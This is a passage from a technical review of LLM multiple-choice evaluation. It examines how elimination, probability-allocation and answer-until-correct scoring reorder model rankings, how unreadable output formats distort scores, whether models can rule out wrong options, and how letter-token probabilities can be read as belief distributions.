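Confidence marking and negative marking changed the ranking no more than a rewording did, so the ARC results give no evidence that they measure a new ability. The other schemes changed the ranking more, and elimination changed it the most.

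However, ARC is a poor test for comparing ranks because most models get nearly every question right. On number-right scoring, 23 of the 31 scored between 0.952 and 0.981, a range of 29 questions out of 1,000. When the researchers reworded the prompt, GLM-4.5 Air answered 12 more questions correctly and rose from 22nd place to 12th. Faulty questions could have a similar effect. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, 2026) audited 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that writing errors tend to lower accuracy and change rankings by more than chance would.

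The published ranks for MMLU and SuperGPQA give more information. The last figure for answer-until-correct scoring covers only 28 of the 31 models because three did not finish.

| Test | Reworded prompt | Elimination | Probability allocation | Answer until correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MMLU | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

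Elimination agrees with number-right scoring much better on the two harder tests than on ARC, though it still changes the ranking modestly more than a rewording does. Answer-until-correct scoring disagrees most with number-right scoring on SuperGPQA, where models have the most to gain from extra attempts. GPT-5.2, for instance, rises from 18th to 3rd.

On ARC, three Claude models account for 57% of the disagreement between elimination and number-right scoring, measured by Σd². Under elimination scoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from joint first to 18th, Claude Sonnet 4 from joint first to 13th, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 12th to 25th. Sonnet 4.5 answered 98.1% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.904 on elimination. A model this accurate could probably identify the distractors as wrong. The loss could come from caution about crossing out options, if the model left one distractor uncrossed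 on 23% of the questions, or from trouble with the format, if it gave unreadable replies to 8% of them.

### Habits, user preferences and cost

The researchers also counted how often each model abstained, crossed out options, stated high confidence and changed its answer after feedback. On both ARC and MMLU, six of the ten models that abstained least were GPT models, as were six of the eight that abstained least on SuperGPQA. Command R+, an open-weight model from Cohere, abstained most often on all three tests. Llama models crossed out few options, and Llama 3.1 70B crossed out the fewest on ARC and MMLU.

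Most models were confident and rarely abstained on the two easier tests. On SuperGPQA they abstained more, reported lower confidence and crossed out a smaller share of the options. This sensible response to harder questions suggests that the richer answers carry at least some information about what the models know.

Rare abstention is harder to interpret. The prompt instructed models to abstain if they were "not confident", but under the stated penalty, abstaining never scores higher on average than answering. A model that never abstains may be overconfident or may have worked out the best strategy for the scoring rule, while one that abstains often may be following the instruction literally.

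Scoring models on how readily they change their answers has a similar problem. After each wrong attempt, the prompt listed the rejected options and told the model not to choose any of them again. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 changed their answers readily, while GPT-5 Nano came last on ARC and second to last on SuperGPQA. A model that repeats a rejected option has disobeyed the prompt, whatever it believes about the other options, so what *Check The Scoreboard* treats as a difference in self-correction may partly be a difference in following instructions.

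The scores on SuperGPQA suggest that this happened often. Trying the options in random order averages 0.5 with unlimited attempts, but 9 of the 28 models scored lower, and Command R7B scored only 0.166. These models must have repeated rejected answers, given unreadable ones or reached a limit on attempts, none of which would show less knowledge than choosing at random.

The strongest practical argument for the alternatives comes from LLM Arena, a website where people vote for the model reply they prefer. Of the schemes tried, answer until correct agreed best with the Arena ranking. In one comparison of GPT and open-weight models on ARC, its agreement was 0.86, against 0.79 for number-right scoring. A variant in which the model answers once and then judges whether it was right reached 0.89. The researchers conclude that users prefer models that can reflect critically on their own answers.

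At most 22 of the models fit that description. With so few models, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.91, which easily includes both of the higher figures. Each comparison uses the same models, so the difference is somewhat more certain than this interval alone would imply, but it could still be due to chance. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that people who chat with a model want it to follow instructions across messages, which answer-until-correct scoring also tests.

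The extra attempts greatly increase token use and running time. On SuperGPQA, the median number of input tokens rose from 1,602 under number-right scoring to 45,695, and output tokens rose from 1,236 to 4,088. Command R+ and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models had not finished after 24 hours, and the researchers estimated that they would need up to a week. Probability allocation used far fewer tokens. On ARC, it roughly doubled the input and added about 70% to the output, and on SuperGPQA it used slightly fewer tokens than number-right scoring.

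### Scores too low for ignorance

The biggest changes in rank under probability allocation come from a few models with strange scores. The scheme uses the Brier score, where lower is better, but the published scores run from about 0 to 1, and higher is better. They fit the formula 1 − B/2, where B is the Brier score over all the options. On this scale, a model that always puts all its probability on one option gets a score equal to its accuracy. GPT-5's two scores on ARC are nearly equal, at 0.980 for accuracy and 0.979 for probability allocation.

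A respondent who knows nothing and gives every option the same probability scores (1 + 1/k)/2 on a question with k options, which is 0.625 with four options and 0.55 with ten. The table compares the strangest results with the score such a respondent could expect under each rule.

| Respondent | Test | Number-right | Probability allocation | Elimination | Elimination with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
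| Knows nothing | Four options | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ARC | 0.885 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.421 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU | 0.754 | 0.002 | 0.142 | 0.319 |
| GLM-4.6 | ARC | 0.966 | 0.483 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| GLM-4.6 | MMLU | 0.875 | 0.461 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Knows nothing | Ten options | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | SuperGPQA | 0.208 | 0.062 | 0.200 | 0.184 |
| GLM-4.6 | SuperGPQA | 0.406 | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.378 |
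| Command R7B | SuperGPQA | 0.153 | 0.529 | 0.172 | 0.027 |

Llama 3.1 70B scored 0 on ARC, most likely because the marking software couldn't read its probabilities and scored them as zero. Ignorance alone can't explain the score. To get 0 with readable answers, the model would have to be completely certain of a wrong option on practically all 1,000 questions, including the 885 it gets right when asked for a single letter.

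The same model's elimination scores also point to a format problem. They were 0.142 on both ARC and MMLU but 0.200 on SuperGPQA, by far the hardest of the three tests. When a penalty was added, the ARC score tripled, from 0.142 to 0.421. A penalty can't raise the score for the same answers, so the model must have replied differently to the second prompt, either by crossing out more options or by using a format the software could read. *Check The Scoreboard* describes the Llama models as reluctant to rule out wrong options, but a reply the software can't read also looks like a refusal to eliminate anything.

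GLM-4.6 is a less extreme case. Its probability score on ARC, 0.483, is exactly half its accuracy of 0.966. This would happen if half its replies were unreadable and the rest scored as well as its single answers, but it could be a coincidence. Both of its scores on four-option questions are lower than someone who knows nothing would get, although it did very well under confidence marking.

These two models account for much of the apparent disagreement. Leaving them out raises the correlation between probability allocation and number-right scoring on ARC from 0.86 to 0.91. With the reworded prompt, the correlation for the same 29 models is 0.94. On MMLU, GLM-4.6 alone contributes 60% of Σd². The overall ranking, which averages scores across the schemes and tests, is also distorted. It puts Llama 3.1 70B last, just below Command R7B, although the Llama model was more accurate on all three tests.

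Format failures this severe occur elsewhere. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark on recruitment decisions, MiniMax-M3 produced valid JSON in only 34% of its 872 replies, compared with about 98% or more for the other systems. The benchmark's software gave zero to replies it could not parse, but a simple text search found exactly one verdict in every reply, and 70% of those verdicts were correct.

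Much of a low score can come from the format of the answers. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) describes a fix to a fault in how Gemini 3 Flash's answers to 114 questions were produced and passed on. The fix raised the share of readable replies from 0.208 to 0.993 and the average score from 0.168 to 0.788. Dividing the average score by the share of readable replies gives 0.81 before the fix and 0.79 after it, so the readable answers were about equally good both times.

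Most models don't have this much trouble with JSON. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that 19 of 21 models produced invalid JSON less than 2% of the time, although GPT-OSS 20B did so in 13.2% of cases. A score near zero can also come from bad reasoning rather than a format failure. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) retried malformed replies and scored only the readable ones, and Llama 3.3 70B still scored zero on one measure of logical consistency. Under probability allocation, however, bad reasoning alone would produce a zero only if the model were certain and wrong every time.

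### Format losses in ordinary accuracy

The baseline may have a format problem. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.863 on ARC with the number-right prompt, level with the much smaller Command R, but 0.940 with negative marking. Only right answers earn points under negative marking, so the model must have answered at least 94% of the questions correctly with that prompt, nearly 8 percentage points more than with the number-right prompt.

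Meta's own results are higher too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 96.9% on ARC's harder questions for the 405B model and 94.8% for the 70B model. On MMLU, it reports 88.6% for the 405B model when the model could reason before answering, compared with 68.9% in *Check The Scoreboard*. Part of that gap may arise because the number-right prompt asked for the letter before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before replying had to choose an answer before working through the question.

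Llama models can return a letter that software can read when the format suits them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that software failed to read 0.0% of a 70B Llama 3 model's answers to ARC's harder questions and 0.9% of its answers to MMLU. For the 8B version, the failure rate was 0.1% on those ARC questions and 25.2% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. If failures become more common as questions get harder, a low score on a hard test will reflect both missing knowledge and unreadable answers, in proportions that vary by model.

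### A uniform answer would come tenth

Command R7B has the opposite problem. It is the least accurate of the 31 models on SuperGPQA, at 15.3%, but comes 12th on probability allocation with a score of 0.529. Someone who knew nothing and gave every option equal probability would score about 0.55, higher than 22 of the 31 models.

Hedged answers would explain Command R7B's score. If a model gave its top choice among ten options a probability of 0.35, spread the rest evenly, and was right about 15% of the time, it would score 0.53. The published averages can't confirm that Command R7B answered like this, but its probability score varies little with difficulty, as we would expect from a model that hedges everywhere. Between ARC and SuperGPQA, that score falls by only 0.13, while accuracy falls by 65 percentage points.

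The Brier score is right to give a low-accuracy model credit for hedging, because hedged probabilities mislead people less than a confident wrong answer would. But Command R7B's 12th place doesn't show that it knows more about the options than its accuracy suggests, because it scored below a respondent with no knowledge. Command R7B and its relative Command R, which rises from 29th to 18th, together contribute half of Σd² between probability allocation and number-right scoring on SuperGPQA.

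Confidence marking may favour hedging in the same way. Its published scores fit a scale on which the lowest mark, −6, becomes 0 and the highest, +3, becomes 1. If that is the scale, a wrong answer at level 1, the lowest confidence level, would score 0.67. A model that guessed at random on SuperGPQA and always chose level 1 would score about 0.68, higher than all but three of the models.

### What the prompts told the models

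The probability prompt tells models that their score is highest when they give the correct answer a probability of 1, and that "the more weight you allocate to the correct answer, the higher your score". This describes the linear rule better than the Brier score, which the prompt never states. A model trying to maximize its score as described might sensibly claim to be certain, and the Brier score would then penalize it for following the prompt.

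In the elimination prompt with a penalty, the stated penalty for crossing out the correct option is N points, but the scoring formula deducts the equivalent of N − 1. With four options, the stated rule makes it worthwhile to cross out any option with less than a 20% probability of being correct, while under the scoring formula the cutoff is 25%. With ten options, the cutoffs are about 9% and 10%. This mismatch is too small to explain the large changes in rank, but it affects anyone inferring a model's beliefs from the options it left uncrossed.

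Like most of the older methods for human examinees, the schemes also change several things at once, in their case including the JSON structure. The reworded control shows the effect of one alternative wording when the answer is still a single letter, but not how much worse a model does when it has to write ten numbers that sum to 1.

All the results come from one run of each scheme. If the models gave different answers on a second run, some of the rank changes would disappear, particularly among the closely matched models on ARC. Repeating number-right scoring with the same prompt would show how much the ranking changes between identical runs.

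### Separating knowledge from instruction-following

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% require answers in a particular format. They recommend testing format skills separately, allowing retries, and checking that the software reads answers correctly. Much of this could be done for the seven schemes with the replies already collected.

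A first step would be to publish the share of readable replies for each model and scheme, with average scores for all replies and for readable replies alone. The average for readable replies could overstate the ability of a model whose replies are unreadable mainly on hard questions, so the fairest comparison would use only questions on which the model gave a readable reply under every scheme. A more lenient parser, like the text search in *EHR-Bench*, might recover many of the unreadable replies.

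The replies under every scheme could also be scored for accuracy. In a probability answer, the model's choice is the option with the highest weight. Confidence marking includes a chosen letter, and under answer until correct, the first attempt counts as the model's answer. If a model's accuracy falls from 97% to 50% when it has to write probabilities, the new response mode has disrupted its choice of answer, whereas a poor Brier score with accuracy still at 97% means the problem is in the probabilities.

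Evaluators could test format skills directly by giving the model all the information it needs to respond. A prompt might say that B is correct and ask the model to cross out every wrong option, or describe someone's beliefs and ask for them as four probabilities. These tasks require no knowledge of the subject, so a model that fails them has trouble with the format. That matters to users who need probabilities, but evaluators shouldn't report it as ignorance or reluctance to eliminate options.

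Even with format failures removed, a low correlation with accuracy would not be enough to show that a scheme measures a new ability, because random noise also lowers correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two requirements from measurement theory: measures of the same ability should agree with one another, and they should be distinguishable from measures of other abilities. If some models really are better at recognizing what they don't know, they should abstain, choose a low confidence level and spread their probabilities more widely on the same questions, mainly those they would otherwise get wrong. Testing this would require the answers to individual questions rather than the published averages for each model.

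## Whether language models can rule out wrong options

An elimination score measures what a model knows only if the model can use that knowledge to rule out wrong options. The elimination scores of the 31 models don't show whether the models can do this. Other experiments test it more directly by asking a model both to choose the right option and to reject wrong ones on the same questions.

### Two options and two ways to ask

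In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) drew 500 questions from each of four tests and randomly deleted wrong options until each question had only the correct option and one wrong one. ARC and OpenBookQA cover school science, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and Social IQa covers social situations. They used two prompts, each with ten worked examples. One asked for the correct option and the other for the incorrect one. The models were GPT-3.5 and three sizes each of two open-weight families, Meta's LLaMA-2 and Falcon.

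With two options, picking the correct one and ruling out the wrong one are logically the same task. Exactly one option is correct, so a model that calls A correct should call B incorrect, even if it has little confidence in A. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain a systematic disagreement between the two answers. With four options it could, because a model may be able to rule out D without knowing which of the other three is correct.

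Chance could still cause some disagreement, since the models picked their words partly at random. Balepur and colleagues therefore asked for the correct option twice and used the agreement between the two runs as a baseline. These are the results without written reasoning:

| Test | GPT-3.5, choosing and eliminating agree | GPT-3.5, choosing twice agrees | Falcon 180B, choosing and eliminating agree | Falcon 180B, choosing twice agrees |
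|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.3% | 97.3% | 91.4% | 97.6% |
| Social IQa | 80.7% | 97.0% | 86.6% | 95.0% |
| ARC | 86.6% | 97.5% | 89.3% | 98.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 72.3% | 98.2% | 89.7% | 96.2% |

Every model was less accurate at eliminating wrong options than at choosing correct ones on every test, although the gap was smaller for larger models. The models with 7 or 13 billion parameters often scored below 50% on elimination, which is worse than random guessing. To score below chance, a model must have some relevant knowledge and use it in reverse. The simplest way to do this is to name the correct option when asked for the incorrect one.

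Suppose a model makes this mistake on a share s of the questions, and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. Its elimination accuracy is then (1 − s)a + s(1 − a), and its two answers agree on a share 1 − s. On this simple account, GPT-3.5 misread the task on about 28% of the OpenBookQA questions. Misreading at that rate would lower elimination accuracy to about 63% for a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time.

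Written reasoning did not reliably help. It raised GPT-3.5's agreement on OpenBookQA to 81.4% but lowered Falcon 180B's agreement on all four tests, to between 69.4% and 79.1%. The worked examples may have made the task harder because they explained why an option was wrong without discussing the other option. This steered models away from the easier method of finding the right answer and naming the other one.

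Balepur and colleagues also read 50 explanations that had led the largest models to failed eliminations on ARC and CommonsenseQA. Most contained either a reasoning error, such as a false premise, or a mismatch with the task, such as an argument that the option was correct. Many of the mismatches came from questions that already contained a negation, such as what someone would *not* do, so finding the wrong option meant handling two negatives. The researchers suspect that training data contain far more explanations of why right answers are right than of why wrong answers are wrong.

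The experiment lacks a reworded control like the one in *Check The Scoreboard*. The baseline repeats an identical prompt, while the elimination prompt uses different wording and examples, and these differences may account for some of the disagreement.

### Elimination as an aid to accuracy

Some researchers use elimination to help a model choose answers more accurately. Usually, software eliminates options based on how strongly the model favours each one as the answer. An improvement in accuracy then doesn't show that the model could name the wrong options if asked.

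*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) tests a two-step method for choosing an answer. The software first scores each option from the model's probabilities, discards those with below-average scores and replaces their text with a placeholder. It then uses the model to score the options again and picks the best of those that remain. With FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, the method beat a single-step choice on five of eight reasoning tasks and came within three percentage points on the others. In a follow-up, it raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points on four logic tasks and lowered it by 2 to 6 points on four tasks that relied on commonsense or social reasoning.

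When the software removed only the lowest-scoring option, the right one remained 91.9% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from removing one of five options at random. The largest gain from elimination was in ChatGPT's accuracy on questions about coloured objects, which rose from 4.8% to 50.4%, but the much smaller FLAN-T5-XL scored 53.8% on that task without elimination. The software had probably misread many of ChatGPT's original replies, so the gain probably came mostly from fixing the format.

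Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, remove options altogether:

1. Find the probability of each option letter as the model's answer.
2. Divide it by an estimate of how much the model favours that letter regardless of the question.
3. Remove every option whose log probability is below the average.
4. Reletter the remaining options, ask again and take the most probable.

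If step 2 produced the hesitant respondent's probabilities, the cutoff would be their geometric mean, about 0.18. The software would remove C and D, the same options the Coombs rule rewards crossing out.

Step 2 was essential because, without it, elimination amplified Qwen2.5-14B's preference for certain letters. The model's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 92.9% to 98.9% when A was always the right answer, but fell from 74.2% to 65.1% when the right answers were in random positions. With the correction in step 2, elimination raised average accuracy across six models by 0.8 points on three-option questions, 6.3 points on seven-option arithmetic and 2 to 3 points on two ten-option tests.

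Zhu and colleagues then changed the last line of the prompt from "Answer:" to "Incorrect Option:" and removed the options that got above-average probabilities. The table compares both elimination methods with choosing an answer directly. All three use the same correction for letter preferences.

| Model and test | Choose directly | Remove unlikely answers, then choose | Ask for incorrect options and remove them |
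|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, arithmetic | 64.4% | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, arithmetic | 79.0% | 85.3% | 64.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 43.0% | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 53.6% | 33.6% |

The models' answer probabilities contained enough information to eliminate options usefully, but the models didn't use it when asked for incorrect options. Unreadable replies can't explain this failure, because the software read the probabilities directly. However, the prompt gave no examples, and the models were base versions, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so chat models might do better.

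In *Exclusion of Thought*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2025) eliminate options only when the model seems unsure. They estimate its confidence in each option and check the gap between the top two. If the gap is too small, they ask again without the lowest option and repeat the check. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 4.2 points across six small models and five tests. However, the method also samples more reasoning when the model is unsure, which could improve accuracy without any elimination.

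Fu and colleagues argue that their method works because models succeed far more often at ruling out a wrong option than at choosing the right answer. The same is true of random guessing. On AQuA, a five-option algebra test, the plotted exclusion accuracy is between about 0.74 and 0.82, while removing one option at random would give 0.80. The models may have had little partial knowledge to use on the uncertain questions to which the method is applied.

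A simpler experiment from the same paper suggests that models don't fully ignore even clearly wrong options. Adding two such options to each question lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 1.5 to 6.3 points, depending on the test. A respondent who could reliably rule out the added options would have scored the same as before.

### Rejecting three out of four

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, by Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), tests elimination on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The study gave two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL 2.5-8B, photos of birds or dogs, each with four descriptions. The prompt told the models to reject three descriptions, and the remaining one counted as the answer. Rejecting three of the four is logically the same as choosing one, so a consistent model would be equally accurate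 either way.

Accuracy fell in 29 of 32 comparisons between rejecting and choosing. On bird questions with long descriptions that left out the species names, Qwen's accuracy dropped from 64.9% to 52.8%. All three exceptions were Qwen's results on questions where the correct description was shorter than the others.

Both models tend to prefer longer descriptions, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues conclude that rejection reinforces this preference. The results support that conclusion for InternVL in three of four comparisons, but not for Qwen, whose accuracy gap between the longest and shortest correct descriptions narrowed under rejection in all four. On birds without species names, for example, Qwen's gap fell from 66.8 points to 50.4.

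### When every listed option is wrong

A model can choose the best of four options, or reject the worst three, just by comparing them, without judging any of them to be wrong. Questions with no right option separately test whether the model can judge options to be wrong.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues replaced the correct description with "None of the above", which became the only valid answer. On bird questions without species names, Qwen selected it 3.2% of the time and InternVL 17.7%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen had chosen the correct description on 64.9% of the questions when it was available. On most of those questions, Qwen evidently ranked the correct description above the other three without ruling them out.

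An easier set of dog questions used distractors from unrelated subjects, and both models chose "None of the above" every time it was correct, so they could use the option when the others were plainly wrong. But when the researchers blurred the photos and left the correct description among the options, InternVL chose "None of the above" 85% to 97% of the time and Qwen only 5% to 10%. Evaluators need to test the option both with and without a right answer among the other choices, because a model that always chose "None of the above" would score zero when a right answer was listed and perfectly when it wasn't.

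Góral and Wiśnios (2024), in *When All Options Are Wrong*, gave older chat models questions with two wrong options and no option to reject both. Some of the questions were simple additions, so failures on these were unlikely to come from lack of knowledge. A model succeeded if it noted that neither option was right or gave the correct sum.

| Model | One option right | Both wrong | Both wrong, with a hint that the answer may be missing |
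|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 14.0% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.6% | 54.7% | 99.0% |

A one-sentence hint accounted for most of the improvement in Gemini and Llama, so they could reject both options once the prompt allowed it. GPT-4o did no better with the hint. It also scored only 82.2% on ordinary questions, which is surprisingly low for such easy sums and suggests that the format was causing errors even there.

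Training models to follow instructions seems to discourage them from rejecting all the options. The base version of Qwen-Math-7B succeeded on 96.5% of addition problems with no right option, compared with 8% for the instruction-trained version. People also tend to assume that one of the options is right. Of 50 volunteers, 14 reportedly missed all three trick questions in a 30-question quiz, although the paper's counts don't quite fit its reported average.

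### Newer reasoning models

Newer models sometimes eliminate options without being prompted to. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), models had to guess the answer from the options without seeing the question. Discarding inaccurate options was one of five strategies in the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The study did not measure how often these eliminations were correct.

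Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, test this more directly on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each of their 2,925 questions gives a description that fits two scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the added fact that the scientist never won the Nobel Prize in Physics rules out Einstein. They use separate yes/no questions to check whether the model knows that Einstein won the prize and that Witten didn't.

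Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini with a low level of reasoning to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but had little effect on GPT-5.2's. Because Gemini helped write the questions, its low error rates may not be comparable with those of the other models.

Missing knowledge explains only part of this. With a high level of reasoning, GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong scientist on 6.3% of the questions where it answered both factual checks correctly. These mistakes made up 53% of its errors. A model can get a yes/no question right by luck, so some of them may still come from missing knowledge.

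When a model got exactly one check right, it erred more often if it had missed the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 46% in these cases, compared with 32% when it had missed the fact about the right candidate. In the Nobel example, the model would think that neither scientist had won in the first case, and that both had in the second. Neither belief settles the question, but knowing why to exclude Einstein seems to help more than knowing that Witten fits.

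The difference was in the same direction in all eight combinations of model and reasoning level, but it was less than 2 points for Claude with high reasoning, and the Gemini results come from only 26 to 49 questions per group. The questions weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so one group's questions may be harder.

When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, errors fell to zero in six of the eight combinations, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The decisive sentence still contained its negation, so these models could handle "never won" when the prompt supplied the facts. They had more trouble when they had to both recall the facts and apply them.

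### Telling the causes apart

A model could fail to rule out a wrong option because it lacks the relevant knowledge, has the knowledge but doesn't apply it, has trouble with negation, or is unfamiliar with the format. Each cause should produce a different pattern of errors, and evaluators can test for each cause by changing one part of the task.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Control |
|---|---|---|
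| Missing knowledge | Errors mostly on questions where the model also chooses wrongly | Put the relevant facts in the prompt |
| Known facts not applied | Errors despite correct answers about each fact | Ask about each fact separately |
| Trouble with negation | The model crosses out the option it would choose | Ask which options could be correct |
| Unfamiliar format | Unreadable lists, or the wrong number of options | State the correct answer and ask for the rest to be crossed out |

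Putting the facts in the prompt tests for the first two causes at once, so Hu and colleagues also needed their separate checks. Stating the correct answer doesn't fully isolate the effect of the format either, because the model must still understand that it should cross out the *other* options. If the model fails, the evaluator can ask for the same kind of list with positive wording, such as every option that could be correct. This comparison works best on questions with clear answers, because switching from crossing out options to marking them can also change how much doubt a respondent tolerates, as it did with people.

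The bird and dog experiments include a partial version of the negation control. In one condition, the researchers asked the model separately whether each description was correct and took the one with the highest probability of "yes" as its answer. With long descriptions and no species names, Qwen scored 58.4% on birds this way, compared with 64.9% for choosing and 52.8% for rejecting three. Compared with choosing, judging options one at a time lowered Qwen's accuracy about half as much as rejecting them did, even though judging involved no negation. Qwen showed the same order on the other three sets of long descriptions, but InternVL did not. On dogs without species names, InternVL did slightly better by rejecting three descriptions than by judging each one.

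Evaluators can also check whether replies they already have contradict each other. A model that chooses B under number-right scoring but crosses out B under elimination has contradicted itself, whichever option is correct. Some contradictions will be random, so evaluators should compare their frequency with how often the model changes its choice when asked again with reworded instructions. If contradictions are much more common than these changes, the elimination score partly reflects how the model handles the elimination task, and a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks partial knowledge.

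## Reading a distribution from token probabilities

In the elimination experiments by Zhu and colleagues, software could rule out wrong options using the probabilities of the answer letters, even though the models did badly when prompted for incorrect options. An evaluator can also treat the letter probabilities as a full belief distribution, so the model doesn't have to follow an elimination rule or write four numbers in JSON.

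### From scores to a distribution

The evaluator writes a prompt with the question, four lettered options and a last line such as "Answer:". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The evaluator takes the scores for the four letters, raises e to the power of each one, and divides each result by the sum of the four results.

| Letter | Score | e^score | Share of the letters' total |
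|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 148.4 | 0.50 |
| B | 4.49 | 89.1 | 0.30 |
| C | 3.80 | 44.7 | 0.15 |
| D | 2.70 | 14.9 | 0.05 |

These are the hesitant respondent's probabilities, but the calculation ignores every token except the four answer letters. If "The" had a score of 9 (e^9 ≈ 8,103) and the rest of the vocabulary were negligible, the model would begin its reply with "The" more than 96% of the time and with A only 1.8% of the time. The normalized distribution would still be 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, because it depends only on the differences between the letters' scores.

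Researchers use both the raw probability (0.018) and the normalized one (0.50) as the model's "confidence" in A. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) calculated calibration error both ways for 125 combinations of small model, dataset and prompt. The two results differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when the same rule identified the model's answer for both confidence and accuracy. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B's error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones. A calibration error therefore means little unless readers know which kind of probability it uses. The letters' combined probability is also worth reporting, because it shows how much probability the model gave to other tokens, which normalization hides.

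### Scoring letters or full answers

In the older method, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full text of each option. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% on ARC's harder questions when it saw each option separately and 93% when the prompt listed them all. Some questions make little sense without the list. For example, "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" if the alternatives are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they are a horse and an elephant.

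Full-text scoring also tends to favor shorter options, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A one-token option with a probability of 0.01 scores higher than a four-token option whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2, since 0.2⁴ is only 0.0016. If the evaluator averages the log probability per token instead, the longer option scores much higher. Borchmann notes that the choice of length correction is somewhat arbitrary and affects how models rank.

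Letters avoid the length problem because each is normally a single token, but the result then depends on how the model handles the letters and their order.

### Audits of benchmarks

In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (August 2026), Song and Park used the letter readout to examine the questions themselves. They ran 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the top option's probability and the entropy of the other options, rescaled from 0 to 1.

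For the hesitant respondent, the three lower probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after rescaling. Their entropy is 1.30 bits out of a possible 1.58, a ratio of 0.82. The near-certain respondent, who put 0.01 on each of the other options, gets the maximum of 1. A high value can therefore mean either that several distractors have substantial probability or that the model has spread a negligible 3% evenly among them.

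This helps explain why ARC had the highest average residual entropy of the four benchmarks, at 0.572, even though the models were almost certain of their answers to most ARC questions. The questions in MMLU varied most on the two measures taken together.

The three models barely agreed on which questions had closely competing distractors. The average rank correlation of residual entropy between models was 0.03 on MMLU and at most 0.18 on any benchmark. Models can differ in what they know, but with so little agreement, we can learn almost nothing general about a question from one model's split among the lower options. Song and Park use the measure only for whole benchmarks.

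To find faulty questions, they replaced the distractors with city names. Accuracy rose to at least 98.5% on every benchmark, and they checked the 30 remaining failures by hand. The replacement had caused 21 of them. For example, one question asked what is *not* part of an atom, so "Paris" was also a correct answer. The other nine questions may have been faulty. In one, a spreadsheet had apparently turned the fraction 1/6 into "6-Jan".

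Experts had already checked 373 of the MMLU questions and found nine flawed. The city-name test flagged two of those nine and none of the sound questions. The test depends only on whether the model's top choice is wrong, so it doesn't use the rest of the distribution.

### Popular wrong answers

A model can assign probability to a distractor because the distractor is familiar. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and correct answers fixed and varied how famous the distractors were, measured by Wikipedia page views. They took each model's most probable letter as its choice. The table gives accuracy for four of their 22 open models on questions that require combining several facts.

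| Distractors | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 44.9% | 41.0% | 31.2% | 29.3% |
| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.3% | 34.8% | 27.3% | 26.1% |
| The three most popular, all more popular than the answer | 45.5% | 42.0% | 31.1% | 33.6% |

One very popular distractor lowered these models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points, but three popular ones did not lower it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names are sometimes easy to rule out because they don't fit the question. Larger commercial models did lose accuracy with three popular distractors, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet falling from 65.1% to 58.7%.

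The paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence. In the last condition, for example, every distractor was more popular than the correct answer, so practically any error would count as choosing something more popular. The reported rate was 99.8% of errors on questions that five models could answer without options.

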